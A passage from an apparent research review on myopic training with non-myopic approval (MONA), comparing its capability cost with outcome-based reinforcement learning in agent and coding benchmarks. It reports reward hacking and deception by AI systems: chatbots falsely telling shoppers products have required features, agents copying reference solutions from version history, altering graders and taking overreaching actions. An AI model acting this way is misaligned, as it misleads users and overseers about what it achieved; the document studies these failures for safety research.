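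Approval based on simulated decisions could therefore recover reward that was lost under MONA in the main loan experiment, but all of that reward comes from breaking the rule.

Some evidence also supports showing outcomes to the overseer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that forecasts are themselves easy to manipulate. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see every product feature. When the reward came from shoppers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, the chatbots learned to mislead. One shopper needed an 8K television, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the options were 8K.

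Their alternative uses a second language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing the result. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. Language models also served as the evaluators in training, but Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots with 200 people. The true utility in the table is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

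| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers who followed the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. A poor overseer can therefore greatly reduce true performance, and outcome information can restore it.

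Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a user in one answer is single-step reward hacking, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would keep outcomes out of the approval and help overseers judge single answers better. The two results are compatible because the simulated outcome in the shopping task showed whether the product met the shopper's needs, which the designers cared about, while the outcome in the loan task rewarded something the designers had forbidden.

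In the shopping experiment, the chatbot could also see a table of the products' true features, but the person whose satisfaction counted as the reward could not. An overseer with access to that table could have marked down the false claim about the television before anyone bought the television. Liang and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show how much of the improvement required hindsight rather than just access to the facts.

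## Software agents and long conversations: what rewards over many turns add

Most of the evidence on step rewards comes from mathematics, where a model usually writes a whole solution in one response and receives one reward. This setup provides little evidence about the optimization horizon because there are no later actions to account for in training.

In each *turn*, an agent takes an action, such as running a command or asking a question, and then sees the result. Many useful turns earn no reward by themselves. To fix a bug, for example, an agent first has to read the code, but reading doesn't make any tests pass, so myopic training rewards reading only if an overseer sees its value in advance.

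### From filtered sampling to reinforcement learning

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, on real software bugs in several stages. The agent receives a bug report from GitHub and works in a terminal, where it can search files, edit code and run scripts. When it submits a change, a test suite checks whether the change fixes the bug.

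The team began with filtered sampling. The model tried each of 7,249 training tasks ten times, and the team trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts (about 9%) that passed the tests. They left out turns with formatting errors, the starting model's main problem.

They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on final outcomes. A successful attempt earned 1 and a failed one 0, minus a penalty that grew with every turn after the tenth. Every token in an attempt received the same credit. In a second phase, they raised the maximum number of turns from 40 to 80, doubled the amount of text the model could handle and removed the easiest tasks.

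| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, at least one success in ten | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Filtered sampling | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, first phase | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, second phase | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

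SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark of GitHub bugs, and the SWE-rebench columns cover monthly sets of bugs that the team kept out of training. Reinforcement learning added 18.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11 to 12.5 points on the monthly sets. The second phase made no clear difference on the monthly sets.

The team used 128 H200 graphics processors but did not report the total running time. They ran more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 1,000 or 3,000 attempts, so the agent made at least 100,000 attempts in this stage.

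*ProCredit* reports a larger gap on AppWorld, a simulated environment in which an agent operates everyday apps. The table shows the share of 168 test tasks that each of three sizes of Qwen3.5 completed.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 17.8% | 19.5% | 37.3% |
| Imitation of recorded attempts | 19.9% | 31.7% | 49.8% |
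| Reinforcement learning on final outcomes (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |

This experiment took far less computing than the bug-fixing one. A run covered about 10,000 attempts at 90 training tasks, and the smallest model reached 62% on a development set after six hours on four graphics processors. Reinforcement learning began from the starting model rather than the imitation-trained one, so the rows show alternatives, not successive stages. The gap of 25 to 46 points also depends on the quality of the recorded attempts, and a larger or better set might have narrowed it.

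### Why the gain is only an upper estimate

Golubev and colleagues gained 18.5 points on the main benchmark by following filtered sampling with reinforcement learning. The change of method probably accounts for only part of that gain, because the reinforcement learning stage also used more training and more data. Filtered sampling made one pass over 6,548 attempts and took about 50 updates. Reinforcement learning took at least 200 updates on fresh attempts, and its second phase also allowed longer attempts. A fairer baseline would repeat filtered sampling, as Uesato and colleagues did for five rounds in mathematics, and use as many attempts as reinforcement learning did.

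The estimate applies only to this amount of reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have widened the gap. Filtered sampling also selects attempts by their results, so the 18.5 points do not measure the difference between training with and without outcomes.

Reinforcement learning can help even when the reward doesn't depend on real outcomes. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, used recordings of expert demonstrations to train a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones. The reward for each action depended on whether it matched the expert's action at that point. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the starting model completed 14.9%. Imitation raised this to 21.7%, and adding reinforcement learning on the same recordings raised it to 34.0%.

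The last gain of about 12 points, or 14 tasks, came without rewards for completing real tasks, probably in part because the model could see its own earlier reasoning and actions while it trained. Under plain imitation, it sees only the expert's earlier actions, but on a real phone it has to continue from its own. Some of the gain in the bug-fixing experiment may have the same cause, and a developer could keep that part without rewarding final outcomes.

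Imitating a stronger model can also close much of the gap. Golubev and colleagues list SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from a stronger model's attempts and reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored slightly higher than their own agent, which has more than twice as many parameters. As with DeepSeek's distilled models, this doesn't show what imitating people would achieve.

The results can also be roughly converted into Leike's units of inference compute. The earlier agent, trained with filtered sampling, solved 43.0% of the bugs at least once in ten attempts, while the final agent solved 39.0% in one. If a developer could always recognize a correct fix, ten attempts would more than make up the difference, so the tax would be at most about 900%. Real developers often can't reliably recognize one, and the two agents' attempts also differ in length. Closing the gap by sampling therefore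 takes much more compute, but the earlier agent could already find most of the missing solutions with repeated attempts.

### Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

Conversations raise the same issue, because a reply can look good now and still lead to a poor result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant writes the function immediately, but the function also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. In another, the assistant asks which method the user prefers and how to handle errors. A language model that judged immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, although the function was wrong.

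To reward the better reply, Wu and colleagues simulate what would happen next. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the assistant continues the conversation for up to *w* further exchanges. The team repeats this to sample several possible futures and gives the original reply the average of

task score + engagement score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1).

The task score measures the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for long conversations. With *w* = 0, the formula scores the conversation only up to and including the reply.

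On a document-editing task, the team compared look-ahead windows of zero (*w* = 0), one, two and three exchanges. They also tested rewards based only on immediate helpfulness or the immediate task score. Looking ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interactive replies than any of the immediate rewards. Longer windows generally helped, and the team thought two exchanges best balanced the improvement against the extra simulation they required.

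The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement over an untrained model prompted to ask questions, so it includes every benefit of training. The absolute gains were modest. With one version of the trained model, a document-similarity score rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of working programs from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%.

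Even the comparison with *w* = 0 shows only how much performance is lost with a short-sighted overseer, not how much would be lost under MONA. The judges who gave the immediate rewards did not consider the future, whereas a MONA overseer has to forecast how useful a reply will be later. Most people could predict that asking about an unclear request will help, so good non-myopic approval might avoid much of the loss.

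A reply that manipulates the simulated user into a higher-scoring conversation would also earn credit, as it would under other approval based on simulated outcomes. On a separate question-answering test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) also separates the two kinds of reward, using one language model to score single exchanges and another to score satisfaction with a whole five-turn conversation. The simulated users were either children or experts. A method that learned at both timescales scored best on whole conversations for both groups, while each of the other policies suited only one group.

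### Crediting each turn for progress

Some agent tasks provide a reward during the attempt as well as at the end. In AppWorld, a task might be to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and turn off two other alarms. Three automatic checks decide whether the agent has succeeded. *ProCredit* reruns these checks after every turn and bases the turn's reward on the change in the share that pass, so a turn that undoes earlier progress gets a negative reward.

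In the paper's example, each newly passed check earns a reward of 0.167, and full success earns another 1 at the end. A turn's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards. The last column is added to show the credit each turn would get under myopic training with the same rewards.

| Turn | Reward | Credit, full horizon | Credit, myopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
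| Set the wake-up alarm to 6:00 | 0.167 | 1.5 | 0.167 |
| Turn off Gym | 0.167 | 1.333 | 0.167 |
| Turn off Work | 0.167 | 1.167 | 0.167 |
| Declare the task complete | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Reading the list is necessary but changes nothing, so myopic training on these rewards would give the agent no reason to do it. It would also give the largest reward for declaring the task complete, although the agent earns this only if the work is already done. For myopic training to work here, an overseer would have to approve of the agent reading the list before changing it. The need for that step is easy to foresee in this task, but foreseeing which steps are needed may be much harder in a task with hundreds of turns.

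Crediting progress turn by turn raised completion rates above those of ordinary GRPO, to 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% for the three model sizes. To find the source of the gain, the team also tried adding only the final progress to the score of the whole attempt, which did not consistently beat GRPO. Crediting each turn as well added 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points, so both the timing and the amount of progress mattered.

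These gains, like those from other step rewards derived from outcomes, strengthen the full-horizon baseline. A developer who gave up this information would therefore lose slightly more than the comparison with GRPO suggests.

Other turn-level rewards have had smaller or less clear effects. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over up to three turns. Their method averaged 51.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. It combined turn-level formatting penalties, discounted credit and partial rewards for failed attempts whose code resembled successful code, so this comparison doesn't show how much each component contributed.

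A turn-level reward can also reduce accuracy if its weight is too high. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) trained a search agent with a reward term that discouraged unnecessary searches. At a weight of 0.1, the term made training more stable and answers more accurate, but at 0.3 accuracy fell.

### Training one turn at a time

Programming with repeated feedback allows a closer comparison of horizons, because software can score every attempt immediately. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scored 0.

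One version learned from single attempts and never saw feedback during training. The other made four attempts in a row, with the results of earlier ones in view, and each kernel received its own score plus a discounted sum of the later scores. The team set the discount factor γ to 0.4. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct at the standard speed and the third is twice as fast. Their scores are 0, 1.3 and 2.3, so the first kernel receives

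0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.4² × 2.3 ≈ 0.89.

With γ = 0, it would receive nothing, even if it contained the idea behind the fast version.

The team tested both versions on 100 new tasks, with 16 separate attempts of eight turns each.

| Measure | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct kernel in any attempt | 82% | 82% |
| Average speed of the best kernel | 0.85 times standard | 1.10 times standard |
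| Average speed per attempt | 0.35 times standard | 0.40 times standard |

Multi-turn training made the best kernels about 29% faster but did not increase the number of tasks solved. When both versions had only one turn at test time, the single-turn version did slightly better. The multi-turn version also practiced using feedback and produced four times as many kernels per task in each training step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards over many turns. A myopic agent could have had both advantages. Baronio and colleagues considered rewarding each kernel only for its own score, but rejected this because it gave no credit to weak early attempts that led to fast kernels later.

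The experiments also compared discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8. With summed scores, 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, even though it gives a score three turns later a weight of only 0.064. A fairly short horizon was therefore enough here, probably because each kernel already receives an informative score.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further in *COBALT* and trained entirely one turn at a time. They first recorded a fixed model writing programs over up to three turns, with a failed test shown after each. During training, the policy received part of a recording and wrote only the next program. Its reward was the share of hidden tests that program passed, and later turns did not affect it.

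Their justification is a property called *one-step recoverability*. If the best possible next program is equally good whatever the model wrote before, then a bad program costs only its own turn:

advantage of a program = its score − the best possible score.

A program that passes 30% of the tests has an advantage of −0.7, but the next program can still pass all of them, so choosing the best program at each turn is also the best long-term strategy. Chen and colleagues note that real models can't always recover in one step, for example when they have misunderstood the problem.

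On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Chen and colleagues' myopically trained version of Qwen3 8B solved 26.8% of the problems at first and 34.9% after three revisions. Two models that other researchers had trained over many turns started higher, at 28.4% and 29.1%, but reached only 30.5% and 33.1%. All three started from the same model but used different training data and settings, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison. The results do show that myopic training can be competitive when each turn has a reliable score and mistakes are easy to undo, unlike sending a message to the wrong person.

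Short-horizon training also did not stop the policy from exploiting bad feedback, since a model can fit a program to a wrong test in a single turn. Chen and colleagues gave models some tests with incorrect expected answers and counted the changes that made a program fit these tests or drift from the original problem. The number rose from 229 before training to 855 afterwards. Adding examples of misleading tests to the training data reduced it to 85.

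### Changing only the discount factor

The studies closest to a direct measurement keep the task and rewards fixed and change how much later rewards count. In *ProCredit*, discounting later rewards caused losses of 3 to 13 points, based on three runs per setting, and results for the largest model varied widely between runs. *ProCredit* changed the discount factor γ only in the credit for separate turns and left the comparison between whole attempts undiscounted.

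The losses came mainly from medium and hard tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, discounting lowered success from 95% to 89% on easy tasks, from 79% to 65% on medium ones and from 19% to 10% on hard ones. On the hard tasks, the average length of an attempt fell from 31 turns to 24.

A further test supports the team's explanation that discounting favors short attempts. The team applied discounting only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded, where it mostly rewards finishing sooner. This lowered the scores of the two larger models by more than 4 points each but did not affect the smallest. A preference for speed therefore explains part of the loss.

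Discounting has had a smaller effect elsewhere. *Back to the Definition* (2026) compares values of the discount factor γ on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the weight of a reward ten steps away from about 11% to 90% of its full value, but success rose only from 95.6% to 96.9% on ALFWorld and the score from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop. WebShop scores did not rise steadily between these values.

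*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that a 4-billion-parameter search agent did worse when training carried less credit across turns. But the paper's method changes how training estimates later rewards while keeping them in the objective, so the result is weaker evidence about how much myopia reduces capability.

Discounting can also help when speed is part of the task. In *GEM* (2025), a small model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, it needed fewer turns and came close to the best strategy, which halves the remaining range each time. The effect of changing γ therefore reflects both foresight and the value of finishing early, and how much a smaller γ hurts performance depends on whether longer attempts are useful.

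### No test of approval without outcomes

None of these agent experiments tests MONA. The phone experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closest, because its rewards depended on an expert's recorded actions rather than on what the agent's own actions achieved.

Each action could earn up to 1 point, with 0.1 for the correct format, 0.4 for the right type of action and 0.5 for an exact match. If the agent chose a different action from the expert, the method substituted the expert's action and let the attempt continue, but only once per attempt in the final version. The credit for an action included discounted rewards from the following turns, up to the next mismatch. Lu and colleagues compared several values of the discount factor, γ, and found that 0.5 worked best and 0 worst.

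This suggests that rewards from later turns help even when every reward comes from an expert's judgment. The screens came from the recordings, so the agent could influence later turns mainly through the reasoning and actions it left in its history. In one test, it had to remember the details of a receipt while switching to another app. A reward for matching the expert's current action gives little credit for writing those details down, but rewards from later turns can give more.

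The result still doesn't measure MONA's cost. Even when γ was 0, the training also included a score for the whole attempt, so it was never fully myopic. An expert's recorded action is only one acceptable choice, but an overseer could approve of a different action or a useful note.

Direct tests are lacking partly because step-level feedback is hard to collect for agents. Oh and colleagues point out that an attempt can take hundreds of actions and that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are irreversible. A developer can't easily return to the same point and sample several continuations to see which action worked best. Irreversibility is less of a problem for MONA, because the overseer forecasts an action's value without having to try it. The overseer still has to judge many actions, although a language model could do this, as in MONA's two-step experiments.

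AppWorld would suit such a test. A language model could score each proposed action before seeing its result, and the agent could train on those scores with γ = 0. AppWorld's existing checks would then measure how many tasks this agent completes compared with one trained on final outcomes for the same number of attempts.

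## Whether the cost grows as systems outperform their overseers

Nobody has measured how much capability an agent loses under MONA when it understands its task better than its overseer does, but proofs and simple environments offer some guidance. Perfect approval would eliminate the loss, but an overseer who could give it would hardly need the agent's judgment, so the more useful results concern overseers who are good but imperfect at a task.

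### One step better than the expert

Farquhar and colleagues considered an expert whose approval of an action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. They proved that a MONA agent trained perfectly on this approval earns at least as much as the expert from any starting point. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the agent never does worse, and it can improve again at the next step. Theorists call this one step of *policy improvement*, and it can take the agent past the expert, whereas an agent that imitates the expert perfectly can only match them.

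Suppose the booking assistant first decides where to look for a restaurant and then picks one. A booking earns up to 10 points. The expert always starts with a review site out of habit and can't read Portuguese.

| First step | What the expert would earn from there | The best booking available from there |
|---|---|---|
| Search a review site | 4 | 6 |
| Phone nearby restaurants | 5 | 7 |
| Read a Portuguese food blog | 1 | 10 |

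The expert and a perfect imitator each earn 4. The MONA assistant earns 7 by phoning restaurants, because that has the highest approval, and then making the best booking it can from there. It doesn't learn to read the blog, because the expert would do badly with the blog. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find the booking worth 10 by trial and error.

A second round of training could close this gap. If the approval reflected what the improved assistant would earn, the three first steps would score 6, 7 and 10, and the assistant would choose the blog. Repeating the procedure eventually finds an optimal policy in any finite problem. But the approval would then depend on what the agent can achieve rather than what the expert understands, so the agent could again learn exploits as well as good plans.

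The guarantee applies to observed reward and assumes the expert can forecast their own results exactly. It also doesn't cover intermediate horizons. In the counterexample with totals of 91 and −91, looking two steps ahead was much worse than looking one step ahead. Only perfect optimization over the full horizon is certain to earn at least as much as optimization over any shorter horizon.

Without good approval, an agent with a short horizon can miss almost all of the reward. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes an environment built to show this. Each decision is between a good action and a decoy. Both are followed by k steps without reward, and after that only the good action leads to a reward, so an agent that looks k steps ahead can't tell them apart. In a 100-step task, an agent that looks nine steps ahead faces nine such decisions and has no basis for choosing in any of them.

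### How often one step is enough

That environment is a worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 ordinary test environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of simple video games and 33 gridworlds. They were not studying safety, but trying to explain why reinforcement learning works well in some environments and fails in others.

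The value of each action, at every position in the 155 environments, was calculated as the average reward that would follow if the player chose all later actions at random. Always taking the action with the highest value was optimal in 104 of the environments. Choosing actions this way is one step of policy improvement on an "expert" who plays at random.

They also trained an agent in each environment with PPO, the standard algorithm used in the gridworld experiments.

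| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| One step of improvement was enough | 80 | 24 |
| One step was not enough | 15 | 36 |

Planning one step ahead and then relying on the random player's values was enough in 84% of the environments that PPO solved, compared with 40% of the others. Planning a few steps ahead was enough in nearly all the environments. An agent with very limited foresight of its own could therefore achieve much of what full-horizon training achieved in these games.

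Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty called the *effective horizon*. Suppose an agent tries every sequence of k actions and then estimates the value of each by playing on at random m times. If there are A possible actions at each step, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m).

With three actions, one step of planning and 81 random continuations, the effective horizon H is 1 + 4 = 5, since 81 is 3^4. The experience this method needs grows with A^H, where A is the number of actions, while in the worst case it grows with A to the power of the full length of the task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

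Later rewards can matter even when the effective horizon is low. Even if all the rewards come at the end, random play can reveal which early actions make them more likely. But the differences between actions can be too small for any overseer to notice. If there are three options at each step and only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward, the correct first action leads to success in about one in 1.2 billion random continuations, and the other two never do. The correct action still has the highest value under random play, but no human forecast is precise enough to detect the difference.

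The result also held when Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, they gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step. One step of improvement still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the environments, and two to five steps were enough in many others.

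*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) reports that when an agent learns from a fixed record of others' behavior, such as records of human work, a single step of improvement often beat algorithms that took many. Each additional step moves the agent further from the recorded behavior, so estimates of its actions' value become less reliable. Repeated improvement can succeed when the record is large and covers many different actions.

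These findings are encouraging but indirect evidence for MONA. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the random player's values from the actual rules of each game, so nobody had to forecast them. The games also offered at most 18 actions and lasted at most 200 steps, while an agent writing an email has an enormous number of options. The results show that a weak player's values can often guide a much stronger player. They don't show whether a person can estimate those values for real work, which is the subject of Steven Byrnes's objection.

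### Byrnes's argument for a very large cost

Byrnes expects the tax to become very large for powerful AI, and possibly infinite, meaning that an AI trained this way could do nothing significant. In his example, an AI tries to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks in private, perhaps for hours, and then prints a proposed step, such as listing the known technical approaches and what their parts cost. An auditor occasionally judges a proposal before anyone carries it out, and training then adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal. Shah later confirmed that this is the same idea as MONA.

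Byrnes stresses how strange this AI's motivation would be. Even an employee who doesn't care about a project knows that people will reply to their emails and that a performance review is coming. The AI in his example cares only about how its next proposal would look in an audit, so progress on the project depends entirely on the approval.

His first objection is that the auditor lacks the AI's knowledge of the project. Suppose the AI is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but only someone who knows the design well could tell. To teach the AI to ask it, the auditor has to rank it above perhaps a million similar questions that wouldn't help, not just find it reasonable.

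An auditor could catch up by redoing the work, but the repeated work adds up quickly. If a developer audits ten proposals at random points in a project, and each audit means repeating everything up to that point, the audits together take about five times as much work as the project.

The second objection concerns information that only the AI needs. In the lidar project, the AI proposes buying a $225 document on laser safety because it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. Suppose a mistake would cost $10,000 to fix. If the AI has a 50% chance of getting the limit wrong, the document saves $5,000 on average. If the chance is 1%, the document saves $100 on average and isn't worth buying. The auditor can't see how uncertain the AI is, and training doesn't reward the AI for being honest about it. The AI therefore learns to request the information that the auditor thinks it needs, which may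 not be what it needs.

His third objection is that an auditor won't approve a good action whose reasons people can't see, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They add that we can be sure Move 37 was a real discovery only because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward is flawed, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be either brilliant or an exploit. The capability lost by rejecting such plans therefore depends on how many of them are good.

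Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, by building a model of the world, planning with it and learning from rewards which situations are good. He warns that his argument may not apply to language models. This limitation is important because a language model starts with habits learned from human writing, including following a plan through, so audits aren't its only source of direction. Farquhar and colleagues point out that myopic training can produce behavior that makes sense over many steps, just as a model trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. In their coding experiment, the MONA-trained model kept writing varied tests although its reward didn't require them.

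His concession that the tax might be zero or negative applied to 2023 systems, and agents have improved greatly since. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. The agents were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgment, where a human overseer may still have more to offer.

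### Ways to help the overseer keep up

The main reply to Byrnes is that judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. The agent can search through a million questions to ask the supplier, while the overseer only has to recognize a good one. This is also why a MONA agent can outperform its overseer.

This reply works best when the overseer can check the reasons for a proposal. An agent could explain that the bolts will sit next to a hot engine and that the tempering temperature affects their strength when hot. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations, but warn that explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely. They also proved that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval. Byrnes expects explanations to turn gradually into manipulation, and even into disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. He still considers this much less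 dangerous than an AI that learns to escape human control.

Overseers could also use AI assistance. In the discussion under the MONA blog post, a reader imagined training a computer-using agent whose actions are about 10 tokens long. Two models would debate each action and a third would judge it, using 10,000 tokens in total, or 1,000 times as many as the agent. Shah didn't think an agent with modest abilities would need a debate, since an ordinary human or language model could oversee it.

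He also suggested making each action larger, so that one step might contain about 100 clicks or commands. In the reader's example, the same debate would then use only about 10 times as many tokens as the agent. Larger steps also reduce the capability loss, because training can reinforce any plan that fits within a single step. But they are harder to judge and leave more room for single-step exploits. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm, which might require very small steps for a very capable agent.

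Shah would also show the overseer the immediate result of each action. Suppose an inattentive overseer approves when the booking assistant clicks "Menu" instead of "Book". Once the menu opens, the overseer can see the mistake and approve of going back. The assistant wastes a step but still books the table. Seeing the immediate result could also settle some of Byrnes's cases. If the supplier's answer shows that the bolts would fail, the overseer can see that the question was worth asking. Seeing the immediate result helps less when the benefit appears only months later.

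Shah thought that such an agent could do useful work, but explicitly took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. The replies therefore answer Byrnes's claim that the AI might achieve nothing of significance, but not his claim that it would be much less capable than its competitors.

His examples suggest that the size of the capability gap matters less than what the agent can explain. An agent may be much faster and more knowledgeable than its overseer and still lose little capability if it can give reasons the overseer can check. The loss should grow when good decisions depend on experience or intuition that the agent can't put into words. Researchers could test this by giving an agent information that its overseer lacks and varying how much of it the agent may share.

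### How much of the reward is false

The capability loss also depends on what ordinary training really achieves. Suppose an agent trained on outcomes passes 70% of its tests, including 15% that it passes by cheating, and a MONA agent passes 52% honestly. The apparent loss is 18 percentage points, but the real loss is 3 if the first agent could only have passed those 15% by cheating.

The MONA team's judgment in early 2025 that there was little serious reward hacking was soon outdated. That June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. METR first looked for suspiciously high scores. It then inspected every run in the three groups of tasks where cheating had produced those scores, and found many more attempts, including failed ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR test in which the model cheated in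 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt did not change that rate.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined programming tasks that agents had apparently solved. They counted cheating only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. The most common method was finding the reference solution in a project's version history. On the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell sharply in the next models.

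| Model | Tasks passed | With confirmed cheating | Without confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, a drop of about a quarter, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. The number of tasks passed without confirmed cheating more than doubled. The test conditions differed between the models, and Luo and colleagues don't know how much of the change reflects training. The results still show that observed reward can be a misleading measure of how much capability a safer model loses.

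Cheating was much rarer on another programming benchmark, where the same method found it in 1% to 13% of passed tasks. The opportunity to cheat seems to explain much of the variation. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks once. Every model cheated on at least three tasks, and 105 of the 646 attempts (16%) involved cheating. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that resembled a general research pipeline and 2.9% on more specialized ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a rate of 57.1% on machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts. A prompt about producing valid results lowered that rate by only 6 percentage points.

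Even results for the same model can seem to conflict. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users had reported. But according to Rogero, the software company Cursor examined 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by this model at its maximum setting and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The tasks in the first study may have offered fewer chances to look up answers. A single rate for a model therefore means little without a description of what the model could exploit.

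AI agents also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. METR found that agents inside AI companies routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when a task was hard. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. If this pattern continues, the reward from ordinary training will be least reliable on the hardest tasks as a measure of what MONA would lose.

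Most of these figures come from evaluations of finished models, so they don't show what share of the reward was false during training, which matters more for the comparison with MONA. One comparison suggests that outcome training can increase cheating. On tasks with tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for the outcome-trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, from the same model family, and calls the difference suggestive. The two models also differ in other training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training.

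A small experiment suggests that training can make the problem worse when a grader accepts the same wrong answer to every question. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. Before training, an average of 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at 16.0%, within the margin of error of no change, but with a learning rate three times higher it rose by about 60 percentage points. The number of grading errors was the same throughout.

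If large models behave similarly, ordinary training should mostly strengthen exploits that work on many tasks, such as finding the answers or altering the grader. A developer who blocks those exploits would remove much of the false reward without shortening the horizon. This would weaken the case for MONA, since its advantage on the coding task came from a flaw that the developers had left in place.

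MONA would also prevent only some of the cheating in these studies. Programmers often look through a project's history for good reasons, so an overseer might approve when an agent does the same. The agent could then copy the solution it finds there. If the final reward depends only on passing the tests, copying is a single-step exploit, which MONA does not prevent.

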